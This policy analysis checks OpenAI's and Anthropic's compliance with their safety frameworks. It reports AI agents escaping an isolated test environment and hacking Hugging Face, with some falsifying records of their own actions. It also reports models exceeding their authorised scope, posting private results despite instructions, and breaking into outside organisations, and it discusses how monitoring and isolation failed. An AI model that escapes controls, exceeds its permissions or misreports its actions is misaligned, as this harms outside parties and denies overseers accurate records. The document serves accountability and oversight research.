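OpenAI also had ways to comply without measuring autonomy. Its appendix suggests several, including requiring human approval for a model's actions, blocking harmful actions before they take effect, and limiting the model's access to the internet, passwords and files. These would have made internal use slower and more expensive, but they protect a company even if it misjudges the model's autonomy.

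Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI was open to this accusation partly because it had written a fairly specific rule and admitted in its system card that its monitoring fell short. A vaguer framework and a less candid system card would have drawn less criticism. A checker should give OpenAI credit for the disclosure, but disclosing the gap doesn't supply the missing safeguard.

### Thresholds that did constrain a company

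Anthropic faced similar uncertainty when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. With that release, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards for the first time. These included filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

Anthropic called the step precautionary. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for ASL-3, but it could not clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models.

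Calling the decision "precautionary" makes it sound more voluntary than it was. Anthropic's May 2025 policy didn't allow it to release a model without ASL-3 safeguards unless it could show that the model was far enough below the threshold. The policy therefore required them for this release, although Anthropic could have delayed the model and studied it for longer.

Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was safe enough for the lower standard, so if it could not measure the danger, stronger safeguards applied. OpenAI's rule, as OpenAI read it, had no such requirement.

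The case is limited evidence of self-restraint. Anthropic had the safeguards ready, so it could comply and still release the model on schedule. It had also narrowed the wording of its ASL-3 security standard shortly beforehand.

On 28 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over safety concerns. According to Reuters' account of the report, internal tests had found that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

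OpenAI's framework may have required this. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. If GPT-6.1 Astra is at least as good at hacking, OpenAI can't release it to customers until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI considers misaligned models and malicious users the two main sources of that risk. If tests have shown that the model tends to undermine safeguards, the framework also calls for the safety case to hold up despite that tendency.

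But a model can exceed its instructions without undermining safeguards or threatening severe harm, for instance by editing files that nobody asked it to touch. That would be a good reason to hold back a product, but the framework wouldn't require OpenAI to do so. OpenAI was also under intense public pressure after the Hugging Face attack and could have delayed the model for that reason alone.

Outsiders therefore can't verify whether the framework forced the decision. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation would probably settle the question, since the group has to state whether the safeguards are sufficient. If the group found them insufficient and leadership agreed, the framework worked as written. If the group recommended release and leadership still refused, the restraint came from the executives.

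## Checking conduct before release, in internal testing and use

A system card describes a model when it goes on sale. By then, its developer may have trained it for months, run thousands of tests on it and let employees use it for real work, sometimes with fewer protections than customers get. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes GovAI researcher Alan Chan as saying that companies' published evaluations may not represent how they have used their models.

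A model that never goes on sale may get no system card. OpenAI withdrew one such model from internal use after it posted some test results online despite an instruction to keep them private. No law required OpenAI to withdraw the model, so the decision is to its credit. But outsiders had no way to know what had happened until OpenAI disclosed it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that this took at least ten weeks, during which OpenAI publicised the same model's success in mathematics.

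### Duties that apply before release

Some duties depend on what a model can do, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. The table lists the main ones at four companies.

| Company | Trigger | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model reaches High in any category | Have High-standard security controls during development |
| OpenAI | A model reaches High in cybersecurity | Have safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |
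| OpenAI | A model reaches Critical in any category | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
| OpenAI | A model reaches Critical, or OpenAI forecasts that it will | Have additional safeguards during development |
| Anthropic | It finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed | Publish an analysis within 30 days |
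| Google DeepMind | A model reaches an alert threshold | Assess how close the model is to the critical level and form a response plan |
| Meta | A model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Stop development |

Outsiders can rarely tell when one of these triggers occurs. California requires the largest developers to report to the state on the risks of internal use, but the public can't read those reports, according to Transformer. Most public evidence about internal conduct therefore comes from incidents serious enough for a company to disclose.

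### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. It had turned off some of the protections it uses in its products to measure what the models could do without them. AI agents (copies of a model that work through a task on their own) got online and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the public could use, played a smaller part.

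Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent going online without permission and using an unauthorised message board |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to a hacking evaluation; on-call staff advise that it doesn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the affected internal service offline |
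| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents get online again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents were online again, and by then Hugging Face had already gone public.

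According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), automated monitors read models' reasoning in many of the company's largest training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not in the evaluations where the attack began. Some staff had seen warning signs in May, but the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized the findings as a failure to notice and act on several warnings.

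OpenAI largely accepts this. The blog post says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", though the technical report says only that they "could have".

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days that two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, some after reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions, which matters for supervision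 because investigators rely on those records.

METR did not assess whether OpenAI had followed its framework. Its review excluded OpenAI's internal investigation and planned fixes, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the outside reviewers could examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. METR says the official period was longer, starting on 26 June, but that nearly all the transcripts it read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's account is therefore the main evidence for why the warnings in May and June didn't stop the tests.

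### Whether the attack showed a Critical model

The attack itself did not breach the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI never promised that its models would not break into another company. OpenAI's duties under the framework depend on how capable a model is, so the attack is relevant as evidence of these models' capabilities.

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, several experts told Fortune that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The experts included Nathan Calvin of Encode, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this.

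A model is Critical if it meets either of two descriptions in OpenAI's framework:

- Without human intervention, it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems.
- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

Johnston acknowledged that the phrase "all severity levels" leaves room for dispute, since the attack may not have used the most severe kind of flaw. But that phrase appears only in the first description, and the second fits the attack better because the agents had a test to pass and worked out for themselves that attacking Hugging Face might help them pass it.

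It is still debatable whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target, and whether something that took 700 agents counts as one model's ability. It probably should count, because anyone who can run a model can usually run many copies of it.

OpenAI later said that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High and that Astra was the first model it had designated Critical. So OpenAI either rated the research model below Critical or never rated it. The attack is fairly strong evidence that the research model was Critical, but without OpenAI's capability assessment, compliance with the duty to halt is unverifiable. OpenAI did quarantine the model's weights after the attack.

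### What the High rules required in July

GPT-5.6 Sol's High rating brought its own duties, and three clauses are relevant to the July tests.

The first is the clause disputed in February, on misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment", which OpenAI had read as covering only models with long-range autonomy. Johnston told Fortune that this defence no longer worked because the model that hacked Hugging Face "clearly has long-range autonomy". He is right about the research model, but the evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker because it played a smaller role.

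OpenAI could also argue that running a test is not "deployment". The scale is hard to dispute, since METR says the evaluation launched tens of thousands of agents. But the framework doesn't define deployment, and OpenAI treats sandboxed research and internal deployment as separate stages in its November post. Deploying a model also usually means putting it to work. The clause therefore probably didn't cover the tests, which would make this a gap in the framework rather than a breach.

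The duty to have High-standard security controls has no such limit, because it applies while OpenAI is developing a model. The framework's appendix calls for several layers of protection, including isolated workloads and strict limits on access. OpenAI says it had tested the isolated environment and that the agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Controls can meet a standard and still fail against a new attack. OpenAI has since strengthened the isolation and reduced access rights, but this doesn't show whether the earlier controls met the standard, so the verdict on compliance is "unverifiable".

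The most difficult clause for OpenAI requires it to act on warnings. If it finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it must check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The responders checked the June alert and traced it to the right evaluation. But there is no public sign of a wider review before the July outage, and OpenAI restarted the hacking evaluations two days after taking the affected service offline. By then it had fixed some of the flaws but had not addressed agents working together to get around its controls.

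"Partly kept" is the fairest verdict. OpenAI could object that the clause concerns the safeguards it relies on when deploying models, but the framework lists restricted internet access and sandboxing among its possible safeguards. OpenAI could also object that the clause sets no deadline, but a review is of little use if the same kind of failure happens again before it takes place.

### Astra and the duty to halt

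Astra is a separate case because OpenAI says Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack. The table lists OpenAI's main steps beside the relevant parts of its framework. Several steps concern reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the framework says |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter controls | Models "forecasted to reach" Critical require additional safeguards during development |
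| 18 August | Said its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and many Astra workloads were still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued | "halt further development" until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize associated risks during development" |
| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical | OpenAI expects to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model" |
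| 3 September | Began releasing Astra | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before deployment |

How to judge the halt depends partly on when the duty began. If only a formal designation counts, the duty began on 1 September, four days after OpenAI restarted the large run. Help Net Security reported in August that OpenAI called its assessment preliminary and had not yet classified Astra as Critical. But under this reading, a company could postpone the duty by delaying the designation.

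The better date is 7 August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. That seems close enough to a forecast to trigger the additional safeguards. It is less clear that it was enough to trigger the halt, since being unable to rule out the Critical level is different from finding that the model had reached it. Still, OpenAI had applied the High rating to GPT-5.3-Codex because of the same kind of doubt, and it would be odd to be less cautious at the more dangerous level.

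OpenAI did not fully halt Astra's development after 7 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that some Astra training and evaluations met the company's new requirements, while a significant number of workloads remained paused. It also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI later said that this pause came after the Hugging Face attack and covered some of Astra's training, but gave no dates. The pause may have ended before 7 August, in which case it can't have been a response to the finding about Astra.

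OpenAI's best defence depends on the word "specified", because the company published a list of stricter controls on 7 August. If that list was enough, OpenAI did not have to halt. Otherwise, it should have stopped the smaller-scale work as well until it had a proper standard.

The list covers isolated testing, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection of the model's weights, and monitoring. But OpenAI was still "implementing" some of these measures, and it didn't say that the list amounted to a Critical standard. The framework's appendix describes safeguards only for the High level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still planning the update in mid-August. The delay is not a breach, because OpenAI had not promised the update. An updated text would probably have made clear what the halt required, though.

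The verdict on the halt therefore can't be verified. Internal records showing when OpenAI adopted a Critical standard, and what Astra work it allowed before then, would settle it. For now, OpenAI deserves some credit for holding back its largest run for weeks, which it says came at great cost.

### Whether the safeguards were good enough

OpenAI must specify safeguards for a Critical model and also have sufficient safeguards in place while developing it. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says that it restarted the large run after its new safety and security requirements "were put in place", and that it believes Astra's safeguards are sufficient for release.

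OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that in a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

A score of zero is more reassuring when it comes from more tests, as is also true when testers try to rule out an ability. A model that makes no attempts in 100 independent tests could still have a true rate of about 3%, and at that rate a run of 10,000 agents would produce about 300 attempts. A company that runs agents on the scale OpenAI did in July therefore still needs isolation and monitoring, even if the rate in testing was low.

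There is less public evidence about the controls on Astra's training than about Astra's behaviour. On 18 August OpenAI said it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and that this took about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. These measures are specific and demanding, but OpenAI judged for itself whether they met the framework's vague standard.

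OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

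An incident on 20 September was a better test, because nobody had planned it. A research model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the internet. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

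Monitoring had clearly improved since July, but isolation failed again less than three weeks after OpenAI said its safeguards were sufficient to release Astra. Neither report gives the research model's risk rating, so the incident doesn't prove a breach of the rule for Critical models. We still can't verify whether Astra had sufficient safeguards during development.

In November OpenAI said it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and that it considers training without live internet access the responsible approach. These practices address much of what went wrong in July, but a checker can treat them as duties only once OpenAI writes them into a framework.

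### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that a review of more than 141,000 evaluation runs had found three cases in which its models broke into outside organisations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. The earliest cases dated from April. Two of the three organisations told Anthropic they hadn't noticed the break-ins.

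Anthropic had asked the models to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text in a fictional scenario. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, against real organisations. Like OpenAI, Anthropic ran its tests without the monitoring it uses on its public models.

The size of the review matters because a spot check would almost certainly have missed these cases. If each break-in happened in a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. Anthropic deserves credit for searching on this scale and publishing the result, although it took about three months to discover the earliest case.

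Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy probably didn't cover these incidents. The current version has no threshold for cyberattacks, and its duties on misalignment concern much larger dangers than a break-in through a weak password. One way to check for a breach is to compare the incidents with the Risk Report in force in April. Anthropic promised to keep its practice in line with that report or disclose noteworthy changes. It would have broken that promise if the report described protections for its tests that it wasn't using and it never disclosed the difference. Without evidence of that, these incidents show a gap in the policy.

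Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks could leave a similar gap because both tie the duties in the table above to capability thresholds. A model below those thresholds could break into another company during a test without triggering any of the duties. Such failures extend beyond OpenAI and Anthropic's summer disclosures. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

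## Telling a legitimate revision from an abandoned commitment

A company can get out of an inconvenient commitment without breaching it by deleting it from the framework first. But companies also revise their frameworks to fix bad rules, and the two kinds of revision can look alike in a change log.

A change to a framework proves little by itself, because the companies said from the start that they would make changes. Anthropic (2023) called its first policy a public commitment to a framework that would "evolve over time". OpenAI called its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) "a living document".

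### A test for changes

A checker can put the same five questions to any change:

1. What did the old text require?
2. Was that duty about to bind the company?
3. Who approved the change?
4. Did the company announce the change and explain it?
5. Did the company replace the old duty with something of equal force?

The timing of a revision is usually the best evidence of whether it is legitimate. Suppose a company has promised to hold back any model that scores above 50 on a test of hacking ability. If it raises the limit to 60 while its best model scores 20, it has probably learned something about the test. If it makes the same change a week after a model scores 55, it is changing the rule to suit the model. It may still have good reasons, but outsiders have less cause to believe them.

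Board approval and public announcement are easier tests to pass, because a board that agrees with the executives will approve a bad change, and a company can announce a bad change openly.

"Equal force" is a demanding standard because the new duty must rule out roughly the same actions as the old one. A promise to publish a report about a risk doesn't have the same force as a promise not to take the risk.

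Changes that make a duty stricter need much less of this scrutiny, even when they come straight after an incident.

### Comparing two versions line by line

The checker starts by placing dated copies of the old and new texts side by side, matching each paragraph to its successor. For every difference, the checker notes which part of the duty it affects: who must act, the trigger, the deadline, the required action, the standard, or the exceptions. Definitions and footnotes deserve attention first, because a company can change a duty without rewording it, by redefining one of its terms. If a duty is missing, the checker looks for it elsewhere in the new text and in companion documents. The checker reads the company's own summary of the changes last, to see what the summary omits.

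A small edit Anthropic made to its policy in April 2026 shows why definitions matter. The policy has a threshold for when AI dramatically speeds up AI research, which version 3.0 described as compressing two years of past progress into one. Anthropic explained that readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specified the rate of improvement.

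The two readings can give quite different results. In a worked example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, for a combined ninefold increase. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so the increase must be

9 × 9 = 81-fold.

Now suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive, and that this doubles the pace of efficiency gains while purchases of computing power continue as before. The increase is then

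3 × (3 × 3) = 27-fold,

which is only one and a half times the normal rate. The company would have crossed the threshold on the productivity reading but not on the one Anthropic chose.

This was a legitimate clarification because Anthropic announced it, explained it and picked the more natural meaning of the original words. A checker should still record that Anthropic resolved the ambiguity in a way that makes the threshold harder to reach.

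### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". This was meant to ensure that when the company reached one level, it would already know what the next required.

In May 2025, on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, Obsolete reported that the company's safety policy still didn't define ASL-4. A company spokesperson answered that the 2023 text was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that Anthropic had originally promised more, because it had also committed to defining "warning sign evaluations" before it trained an ASL-3 model.

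In March 2025, Anthropic replaced the old promise with a general commitment, added in version 2.1, to re-evaluate its capability thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards. This is useful, but Anthropic now reconsiders its thresholds after reaching a new level, whereas the 2023 promise required it to work out the next level before reaching the current one.

The approval process was formally proper. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to hold it accountable. The Trust can't veto changes. Obsolete noted that Anthropic's website listed only four directors in May 2025, although TIME had reported that the Trust would appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024.

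Anthropic changed the text before it released an ASL-3 model, so there was no breach. But it gave up a specific promise as the promise was coming due, and it never fully defined ASL-4. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally left the later levels "largely undefined" and had "hoped" to develop them, although in 2023 it had used the word "commit".

### The ASL-3 security footnote

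Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed which attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) took effect on 31 March, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) replaced it on 14 May. The two documents have identical opening paragraphs, and the change is in a footnote that lists the attackers the standard doesn't cover.

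Anthropic says the old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new footnote excludes any insider who is either sophisticated or state-compromised.

| Insider trying to steal the model's weights | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsophisticated, acting alone | Not excluded | Not excluded |
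| Sophisticated, acting alone | Not excluded | Excluded |
| Working for a state, but not highly sophisticated | Not excluded | Excluded |
| Working for a state and highly sophisticated | Excluded | Excluded |

Anthropic called this a "minor revision". The change is short, but it matters because a skilled engineer with a grudge and access to the model weights is one of the more plausible people to steal them.

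Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, later gave some background to the edit in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that people at the company disagreed about what ASL-3 security was for. Some thought it should stop even sophisticated technical staff with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a less demanding standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without some of the controls it built.

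He doesn't connect this disagreement to the footnote, but the new wording matches the lower standard. Anthropic probably found that it couldn't meet the wider reading by launch and adopted the narrower one. Stating the narrower reading in the text was better than claiming a standard the company hadn't met.

Even so, the change does badly on the test. Anthropic made it days before the duty would have taken effect, gave little public explanation, and didn't replace the protection it removed. The 2026 policy does recommend that a developer whose AI can automate research be able to withstand malicious employees with the highest level of access. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it alone.

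### Version 3 and the commitment to pause

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. Until then, Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The nearest equivalent in the latest version, 3.4 of 8 July, applies only when Anthropic is ahead of its competitors.

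| Part of the duty | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model is capable of causing catastrophic harm | Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will |
| Action | Don't train or deploy it | Delay development and deployment "as needed" |
| Standard | Safeguards keep risks "below acceptable levels" | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
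| When the duty ends | The safeguards are in place | The argument is in place, or Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |

The new trigger is much narrower, and a rival can end the duty by catching up.

Anthropic explained the change at length. It had found that models approached its thresholds without clearly crossing them. For instance, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't strong enough to show that the risk was high. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped. Some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

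Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's intent. Openly deleting a commitment is better than keeping one that requires nothing.

The duty was not yet binding, but it was getting close. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached a lower threshold for automated research. That threshold required only a written case about misalignment, not a pause. But according to Karnofsky, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years.

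Anthropic replaced the commitment mostly with disclosure, through a roadmap of public goals, regular Risk Reports, and outside review of some of those reports. Several of these duties are new and worth having. Anthropic must publicly acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review.

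The requirement for the Trust's approval comes closest to matching the old commitment's strength, because it lets someone other than the executives refuse. But the policy doesn't specify when the Trust and the board must refuse. Anthropic passes the test on approval, announcement and explanation, but it concedes that it has not replaced the commitment to pause with an equally strong one.

### OpenAI's changes of April 2025

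OpenAI took a different approach to competitors. It kept its rules and added an exception. On 15 April 2025, in a post that accompanied the second version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. As *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the post, OpenAI would first have to

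- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

This clause is unusually easy to check because it requires a public acknowledgement. If OpenAI lowers its requirements because of a rival and doesn't announce it, it has broken its commitment. In its 2026 disputes with the Midas Project, OpenAI argued about what its rules meant and did not claim that a rival had triggered the exception.

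The conditions on overall risk and on more protective safeguards are weaker than they look, because both depend on what rivals do. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 20%. OpenAI could lower its own rate to 30% and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that the overall risk has barely risen, since anyone with bad intentions would already be using the rival's model.

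The clause is best described as a standing permission to revise. It didn't release OpenAI from a duty that was about to apply, and OpenAI announced it publicly. On paper, it also preserves more than Anthropic's current policy does. OpenAI's requirements apply unless a rival behaves badly, whereas Anthropic's strictest commitments apply only if it has a clear lead or can be confident that other relevant developers are being equally careful.

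The April 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the dangers OpenAI tracked. OpenAI had adopted five criteria for tracking a risk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't meet these criteria.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He pointed to the Critical level in the first version, which described a model persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model could plainly do severe harm. OpenAI's argument is stronger for today's milder forms of persuasion, but it could have kept the Critical level and dropped the others.

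OpenAI at least explained the removal. It was less open about backing away from its commitment to test customised versions of its models, so Adler asked it to be clearer. Harmful manipulation returned 13 months later in OpenAI's governance framework, but only as a subject of exploratory work.

The revision also added duties. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the first version had covered in a single "extremely frustrating" sentence. It also complained that the text "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hadn't said how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI read the new rule on misalignment narrowly when it released GPT-5.3-Codex ten months later.

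### The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced another rewrite of its Preparedness Framework on 18 August 2026 (Kanchwala, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*), 11 days after it warned about Astra's hacking ability.

OpenAI appears not to have published the new text by late November, though it had published several posts about its practices. In the most recent, from 18 November, OpenAI describes new "safety cases", a requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and tests in which its strongest models try to escape their isolated environments. These all sound stricter than before, but the April 2025 text still applies until OpenAI writes them into a framework.

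The timing would count heavily against any loosening, because the rules for Critical models already apply to Astra. When the new text appears, a checker should look at four passages first:

| April 2025 rule | A change that would weaken it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI halts development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI may continue while it develops them |
| Models rated High for cybersecurity need misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | The rule applies only to models with long-range autonomy |
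| The Safety Advisory Group reviews whether safeguards are sufficient | The group "may" review them, as in the November post |
| OpenAI publicly acknowledges any adjustment it makes because of a rival | OpenAI no longer has to announce it |

If OpenAI limited the misalignment rule to autonomous models, the wording would match what the company says it always meant. The change would still be a revision, and it wouldn't settle whether OpenAI followed the old wording in February.

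### Karnofsky's case against hard commitments

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these policies with METR in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He began pushing for version 3 the following month, so the rewrite wasn't a sudden response to a particular model. His views are his own rather than Anthropic's.

Karnofsky argues that the old commitments harmed Anthropic's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require it to pause or slow down alone, which would badly hurt the company and, he thinks, do little for the public. Everyone who assessed a model knew this, so they were under pressure to find that the model fell short of the threshold or that the safeguards were nearly ready.

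He also thinks the commitments directed effort badly. Staff worked urgently towards ASL-3 because they could see how to reach it, but ASL-4 seemed so far out of reach that they could only try long shots or make small improvements and hope the deadline was far off. He prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable, and gives the example of a runner who goes faster chasing a personal best than a world record.

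He answers the charge of breaking a promise by saying that the right to revise was always there. METR's original 2023 proposal suggested that a careful developer might continue if others were racing ahead. Anthropic's policy also warned that the company might drop key commitments if its competitors didn't make similar ones.

That is accurate, but METR's version of the exception had conditions. A company using it was supposed to try every other way of reducing the danger first, and to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic removed the commitment without ever invoking such an exception, while maintaining that the risk from its models was low. Karnofsky considered waiting and invoking the exception later. He decided against it partly because the company would have had two conflicting plans in the meantime, and partly because he expected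 people to ignore the warning.

### What the critics' evidence shows

In a reply below the post, one commenter says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. He links to one such conversation, with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. He says employees often dismissed his objection that the company could simply change the text. He believes Anthropic broke a promise, regardless of what the document allowed.

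He also says he predicted this outcome. Anthropic employees had told him that the company would either withstand state-backed hackers or pause. He thought this was unachievable and told people to assume that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it.

The two men agree on more than their tone suggests. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He also sees no plausible way to reach that level of security in time without something like a pause. So the company couldn't meet the commitment while continuing at full speed, yet people inside it presented the commitment as firm. Readers who relied on it in 2024 expected something Anthropic would not carry out.

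This supports the critics' main point that a promise gives little assurance if the company drops it when the time comes to keep it. But it doesn't show that Anthropic should have kept the promise. If Karnofsky is right that no leading company would pause alone for long, leaving the promise in the policy would only have delayed the point at which Anthropic broke it.

The evidence that firm commitments change behaviour is mixed. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for help with weapons, because it got many busy teams to work on the same goal. At the time, the company still had to have safeguards ready before a launch. He thinks the policy worked mainly because of publicity and embarrassment, rather than the threat of a halt, but it involved both, so we can't tell from its record which mattered more. The commenter doubts the achievement was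 large. He estimates that anyone can jailbreak almost any model with about ten hours' effort, though he admits he has spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

Karnofsky's account of the pressure on risk assessments is credible because it is first-hand and against the company's interest. But he also led the rewrite. He says Anthropic didn't make unreasonable calls, so the harm he describes was mostly one he feared.

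### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Less than nine months after the rewrite, a disclosure by Anthropic partly tested both positions. On 10 November 2026, in a filing ahead of its stock market listing, the company disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company relied on its expectations for future models and the overall speed of its progress, not on its current models' performance. In the system card for its newest model, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged, with uncertainty, that the model itself had not met the threshold.

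The top research threshold in the 2025 policy was also about dramatic acceleration, and Karnofsky says that crossing it would have required a pause or slowdown. For the critics, the timing is strong evidence, because Anthropic dropped the commitment months before it announced reaching a similar point. But the match isn't exact, since the older threshold concerned what a model could do. Anthropic might still have judged in November that no model had crossed it.

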